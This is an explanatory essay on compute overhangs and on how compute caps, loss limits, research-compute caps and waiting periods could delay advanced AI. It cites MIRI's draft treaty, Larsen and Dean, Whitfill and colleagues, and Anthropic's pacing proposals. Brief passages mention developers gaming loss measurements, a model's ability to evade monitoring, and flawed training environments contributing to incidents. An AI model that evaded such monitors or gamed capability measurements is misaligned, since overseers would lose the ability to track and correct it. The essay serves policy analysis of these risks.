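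The years after 2017 show how this can happen. When Vaswani and colleagues published the Transformer, the five-year-old Titan could have delivered about 8,000 times the base model's training compute in 90 days. Three years later, OpenAI trained GPT-3 with more than 90,000 times the base model's compute. Supercomputers improving by 1.7 times a year would have needed about 20 years to grow that much. Progress was therefore very fast, but it came in several steps, including GPT-2. OpenAI's loss record may show a smaller case in 2026, if gw is right that the company applied two years of improvements together.

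Progress may be slower if the best methods show their value only in large runs. Researchers would then tend to find them only as their budgets grew, which would leave less unused computing power when they did. Gundlach and colleagues also argue that developers must keep investing in more compute to get the full benefit of such methods. The Transformer only partly supports this account, because its advantage was already clear at around 10^18 FLOP, thousands of times less than the largest machines of 2017 could deliver.

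Even a large jump in usable computing may bring a fairly modest improvement. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* found that exponential growth in computing produced only linear gains in the five fields it studied. If language models behaved the same way, a thousandfold jump would bring as much improvement as ten doublings, or about twelve years of progress at one doubling every 15 months.

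Computer chess also improved more smoothly than its overhang might suggest. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no sudden jump between 1984 and 2018 worth more than ten years of earlier progress. The most notable jump, in 2008, was worth four years, and Hippke suspects it is a quirk of one rating list. Programmers found improvements one at a time and used each as they found it, so the ten-year overhang never disappeared all at once. A sudden jump is more likely when many improvements arrive together, or when a pause has kept people from using chips or methods they already have.

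Chess programmers had also adapted their programs to each new generation of PCs. Nobody was training language models on the largest supercomputers of 2005, so the first team to try it with good methods could have made a bigger jump than any recorded in computer chess.

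## How long limits on computing could delay capable systems

In 2005 a few organisations had enough computing power to train GPT-2 but did not know how. Under a limit on computing, developers would instead know the methods but lack the chips or the permission to use them. The limit might come from a treaty, a company's own promise, or a shortage of chips and electricity. Better methods would gradually make up for the missing compute.

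Suppose a system needs R times as much effective compute as the limit allows, and better methods multiply the value of each permitted FLOP by g every year. The system becomes possible after t years, when g^t equals R, which gives

t = ln R / ln g

If a cap limits training runs to 10^24 FLOP and a system would take 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, R is 100. t is the full delay only if somebody could train the system today without the cap. The last two columns of the table cover the case where nobody could, assuming that developers without a cap would also start at 10^24 FLOP and then increase their training compute 4.3-fold a year, about the recent rate.

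| Yearly gain, g | Years needed under the cap | Years needed without it | Delay from the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | 10.2 | 2.4 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Because R enters as a logarithm, a cap 100 times stricter only doubles the years needed. The value of g matters more, and researchers disagree about it. The lowest figure, 1.57, comes from the 2026 experiment that combined each year's open recipe with each year's text. Its runs had fixed budgets, which resembles work under a cap, but those budgets were at least 100,000 times smaller than 10^24 FLOP. Ho and colleagues' estimate is close to 3, and Epoch AI's best guess for all training is 10. The unexplained acceleration that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's loss record widens the range further.

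### How a limit could slow the search for better methods

The formula treats g as fixed, but a cap could lower it. Some methods save much more compute in larger runs, as the Transformer does compared with the LSTM, and developers who can't increase their compute budgets miss those additional savings. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that methods might improve half as fast if training compute stayed constant. In Forethought's earlier calculation for 2017 to 2025, the gain at a constant 10^18 FLOP was close to the square root of the gain on growing budgets, as it would be if methods improved half as fast.

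If progress were half as fast, a threefold yearly gain would become 1.7-fold, and making up a factor of 100 would take 8.4 years instead of 4.2. The historical figures depend heavily on one invention, the Transformer, so they are a weak guide to future gains.

Researchers also need computing to test new ideas. Barnett used the compute estimates for the Transformer and the 35 other methods to ask which of them researchers could have developed under two kinds of cap. A FLOP cap limits how many operations somebody may run in a given period, for example 10^21 a month. A hardware cap limits the combined speed of the AI chips somebody may own. A cap of 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s would allow five H100s or 16 of the older A100s.

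Capping total operations at the compute used to train GPT-2, roughly 10^21 FLOP, would have ruled out about half of the 36 methods. A hardware cap of eight H100s would also have ruled out about half, but not exactly the same ones. Nine of the 36 used a negligible number of FLOP, mostly because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently and need only a short test, but some of these nine need many chips at once. ZeRO, for example, which divides the training program's data among chips, was developed on hardware with the speed of about 50 H100s.

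Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically. The hardware cap looks even weaker over longer periods. At 40% utilisation, eight H100s perform about 10^23 FLOP in a year, so their owner could repeat the experiments behind the Chinchilla rule in about 13 months. Half of the methods can also account for more than half of the progress. The Transformer accounts for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues found, and its published experiments fit well under the GPT-2 cap.

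The count may also understate the effect of a cap. Barnett's figures leave out failed attempts and most of the later work that confirmed a method at larger scale. The list has no reinforcement learning methods and none that companies kept secret.

The compute used to develop new methods is also growing. Among methods that used a significant amount, the total rose 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), while computing per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year. If the trend continues to 2028, the median method will take 10^24 FLOP to develop, and the median hardware will match about 1,000 H100s. A cap at GPT-2's level would then block far more than half of new methods, unless researchers use that much compute only because they have it, and Barnett's data can't show whether they do.

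### A forecast with slower growth in computing

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which research depends entirely on computing. It measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do software tasks that AI agents complete half the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

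In the model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of current methods, A. Researchers improve A at the rate

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

where E is the compute spent on experiments. A positive β means that improvements get harder to find as methods get better, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. After a while, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Because the time horizon and total research compute had both grown at steady rates, Whitfill and colleagues conclude that halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of the time horizon.

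One analysis uses OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. Agents would then reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

To test one part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared small and large models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share the same training methods. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose almost linearly with training compute, and one slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared. The line flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute. When the forecast allows for this flattening, the predicted delay in reaching one-week tasks increases from two years to seven. Whitfill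 and colleagues acknowledge that two families are not much evidence.

In the forecast, compute keeps growing, but more slowly. A strict cap on all research computing would be more severe. If E is constant, progress in methods falls towards zero under the equation, so the delay formula with a fixed g would greatly underestimate the delay.

An appendix adds human researchers to the equation. It uses estimates for OpenAI in which labour has a weight of 0.67 and compute 0.33, λ/β is 0.95, and the staff grows 1.6-fold a year. If experimental compute stayed constant and hiring continued at that pace, methods would eventually improve about 1.35-fold a year (exp(0.95 × 0.67 × ln 1.6)). Making up a factor of 100 at that rate would take about 15 years. The time needed in this version would be somewhat shorter, because progress would slow to that rate gradually.

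Whitfill and colleagues state that their main model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems that do research improve AI ever faster without more chips. People who expect one will find the long delays the model projects unconvincing.

### Room below a cap

Under many possible caps on training compute, developers could build much better models than the first ones trained with that much compute, even without new inventions, as the comparison of gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 shows. A limit on pretraining alone also wouldn't restrict the training that follows it, which Mowshowitz credits with almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* notes that companies had increased compute for reasoning training much faster than for pretraining, at a rate they probably couldn't sustain for much more than a year. A cap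 on all training would also limit that growth.

AI systems now also do part of the research. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. METR's *Notes* summarise Thomas Kwa's argument that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase means coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done.

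Doubling research labour once would raise g only temporarily. In Whitfill and colleagues' version with labour, methods would eventually become about 1.55 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. Lasting acceleration requires AI labour that keeps growing, and AI researchers need chips to run on. A cap on the size of single training runs would leave those chips available, while a cap on all computing for research would restrict both the AI researchers and their experiments.

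### Treaty thresholds and a falling cap

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, published a draft international agreement in November 2025 that combines limits on training and research. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

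The upper threshold would have allowed Chinchilla, which took 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Grok-3 exceeded that threshold by an estimated factor of 460. An unmonitored set of 16 H100s, at 40% utilisation, would need about five years for a run of 10^24 FLOP, so small owners pose little danger at first. But if training efficiency tripled every year for four years, the same chips could match the results of today's 10^24 FLOP run in about three weeks.

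Regulators could respond by lowering the cap as methods improve. To hold effective compute constant, they would have to divide it by g every year. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would fall to about 4 × 10^21 after five years if g is 3, and to 10^19 if g is 10. A machine with eight H100s could complete a training run of the larger size in 15 days and one of the smaller size in less than an hour. Regulators would then have to enforce the cap on thousands of laboratories, companies and private owners.

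MIRI's draft therefore also prohibits research that would make AI systems more capable or cheaper to train. Anyone who wants a long delay has reason to consider this, because a cap alone would need a very large R. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, wants to postpone superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). To hold back a system for 14 years, from 2026 to 2040, a cap alone would need an R of about 550 if g is 1.57, nearly 5 million if g is 3, and 100 trillion if g is 10.

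A ban on research is harder to check than a ban on large training runs, because experiments can be small and the same work may make a model both cheaper and safer. About half of the methods in Barnett's study needed no more hardware than one machine with eight H100s.

### Limits based on loss

A limit on loss, unlike a limit on computing, does not have to be lowered repeatedly. Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain pretraining loss until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting new transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test.

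Better pretraining methods and extra compute both lower the loss and bring a developer closer to the limit, so the limit works roughly like a cap on effective compute. The limit might apply soon. At the pace Cotra and Denain measured after February 2026, a developer would go from a loss of 0.76 to 0.69 in about five months, compared with about three years at the 2022–2025 pace.

Companies would first have to agree on how to measure loss. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. If a tokenizer produced 30% more tokens for the same text, a loss of 0.80 per token would fall to about 0.62 without any improvement in prediction. Measuring loss per byte would remove this difference.

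Cheating is a more serious problem. Larsen and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its measured loss would be infinite because it gives zero probability to tokens that do occur. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss a subtler one. They would also have to decide whether a company that trains its model to predict several tokens at once is cheating or making an honest technical choice.

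Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool, but 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes three drawbacks he sees in using it as a limit. The limit would miss progress from reinforcement learning. It would also stop a weaker model first, because GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than the reasoning model o3 but scores 137 on Anthropic's internal capability scale, compared with 149 for o3. Companies could also change their training to make the loss look worse while barely reducing the model's ability.

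Kaplan also expects companies to shift their efforts to reinforcement learning if the limit applies only to pretraining. He thinks that could increase the risk that AI behaves in unintended ways. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

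Larsen and colleagues share part of this concern. They think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. They also expect companies to keep finding better pretraining methods while the limit is in force. They still support the proposal as a start that others could extend, but they would prefer a version that also limits research on pretraining methods.

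### Limits on research and Anthropic's six-week delay

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies cap the share of their computing used for research that makes AI more capable. This research includes experiments, training, data generation and the AI agents that help with all three. Companies would first log all their computing, sort it by purpose and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% of its computing for such research.

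Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on computing used to improve AI capability, starting in January 2027, would delay the rapid phase of AI improving AI by a year. Companies could still use the rest of their chips to serve customers or do safety research. Separating safety research from capability work is difficult because many projects advance both, and Larsen and Dean count any computing that improves capability towards the cap.

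Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers a different way to slow progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In a second essay on 30 November, he proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to improve future models. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

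*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of what these measures would achieve. Lifland thinks the first figure in the table is slightly too low.

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait after every new model | about 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all office work |
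| 60- to 90-day wait after every new model | about 2 months and 3.5–5 months |

The six-week delay has such a small effect because Anthropic's other research continues. Its researchers can test new methods in smaller runs and improve existing models in the meantime. If methods improve threefold a year, a run that starts six weeks later gets about 14% more from each FLOP, and at tenfold a year it gets about 30% more. The delayed model is better than the one that would have been trained on schedule, which makes up for much of the lost time. The main loss is that researchers go six weeks without the new model's help.

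A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new AI model, and each delay slows work on the next one. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same organisation's model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are modest because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. The 60-day wait would add about a third of a year, whereas Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

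Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Even holding back six generations of models for 14 days each would add only 12 weeks of delay.

All these estimates depend on assumptions about how much AI systems speed up research, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high. The differences between the measures are more reliable than the exact number of days, because they follow from which activities each measure allows to continue. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would combine a cap on research computing, which takes effect immediately, with waiting periods, whose benefits last longer.

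### When a limit ends

A temporary limit can create a hardware overhang. Suppose training is capped for two years, while methods improve threefold a year and companies keep buying enough chips to expand their largest training runs 4.3-fold a year if the cap weren't there. When the cap ends, they can multiply effective compute by (3 × 4.3)², or about 166, in a single run. Without the cap, they would have reached about the same level by then, but the intermediate models would have given people time to adapt.

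This concern predates the current proposals. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists the argument that faster work now makes later progress smoother, and that this might matter more than extra time. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to stop AI progress and resume it later from a worse position. He distinguishes this from pacing, in which governments or companies adjust the speed of development to how well institutions are coping.

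The size of the jump would depend on whether companies keep buying chips and doing research under the limit. If they stop buying chips because they can't use them for training, the gain in the two-year example is only ninefold, all of it from better methods. If research stops too, there is hardly any jump. But companies have reasons to keep buying chips to serve their customers, and a cap such as Larsen and Dean's would leave those chips available for a sudden return to research.

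Larsen and colleagues accept that nearly every way of slowing AI creates some kind of overhang. They think the overhang does more harm than good only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. Governments could also raise a limit in small steps, or keep it permanently. Small steps would prevent the largest jump only if every major developer followed them, because a developer that broke the agreement could immediately use all the methods it had accumulated. Outsiders could do the same with stolen or leaked methods.

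### Past shortages and future caps

The computers of earlier decades are an imperfect guide to the effects of a fixed cap on computing. For most of that time, any laboratory could wait for faster machines, and three to five years of waiting would have matched the 23-fold saving in computing from retraining GPT-2 with 2026 methods. Under a fixed cap, progress could come only from better methods, and if these improved 1.57-fold a year, a saving of that size would take seven years. In this respect, the past may make a strict cap look less effective than it would be.

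In other respects, the past makes a cap look more effective than it would be. Researchers in 1995 didn't know that training a model to predict large amounts of text would produce a useful system. Developers under a cap in 2027 would know this, and would have published training methods, enough text and many trained models. They could use the larger models to write training material for smaller ones, as Microsoft did for phi-1. People could also keep running existing models unless the agreement covered those too.

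The effect of a cap also depends on its level. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM disappears in tiny runs but is already large at 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the threshold in MIRI's draft. Under the draft's training limits alone, researchers could still discover methods like the Transformer, though perhaps not ones whose benefits appear only above 10^24 FLOP.

The old shortage also affected every country and company without enforcement, whereas a deliberate cap holds back only those who comply. Lifland expects that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, far longer than the United States' lead over China, and concludes that the two countries would probably have to agree to slow down. The history of computing has no example of rivals who had the knowledge and chips to build a much stronger system but held back for years.
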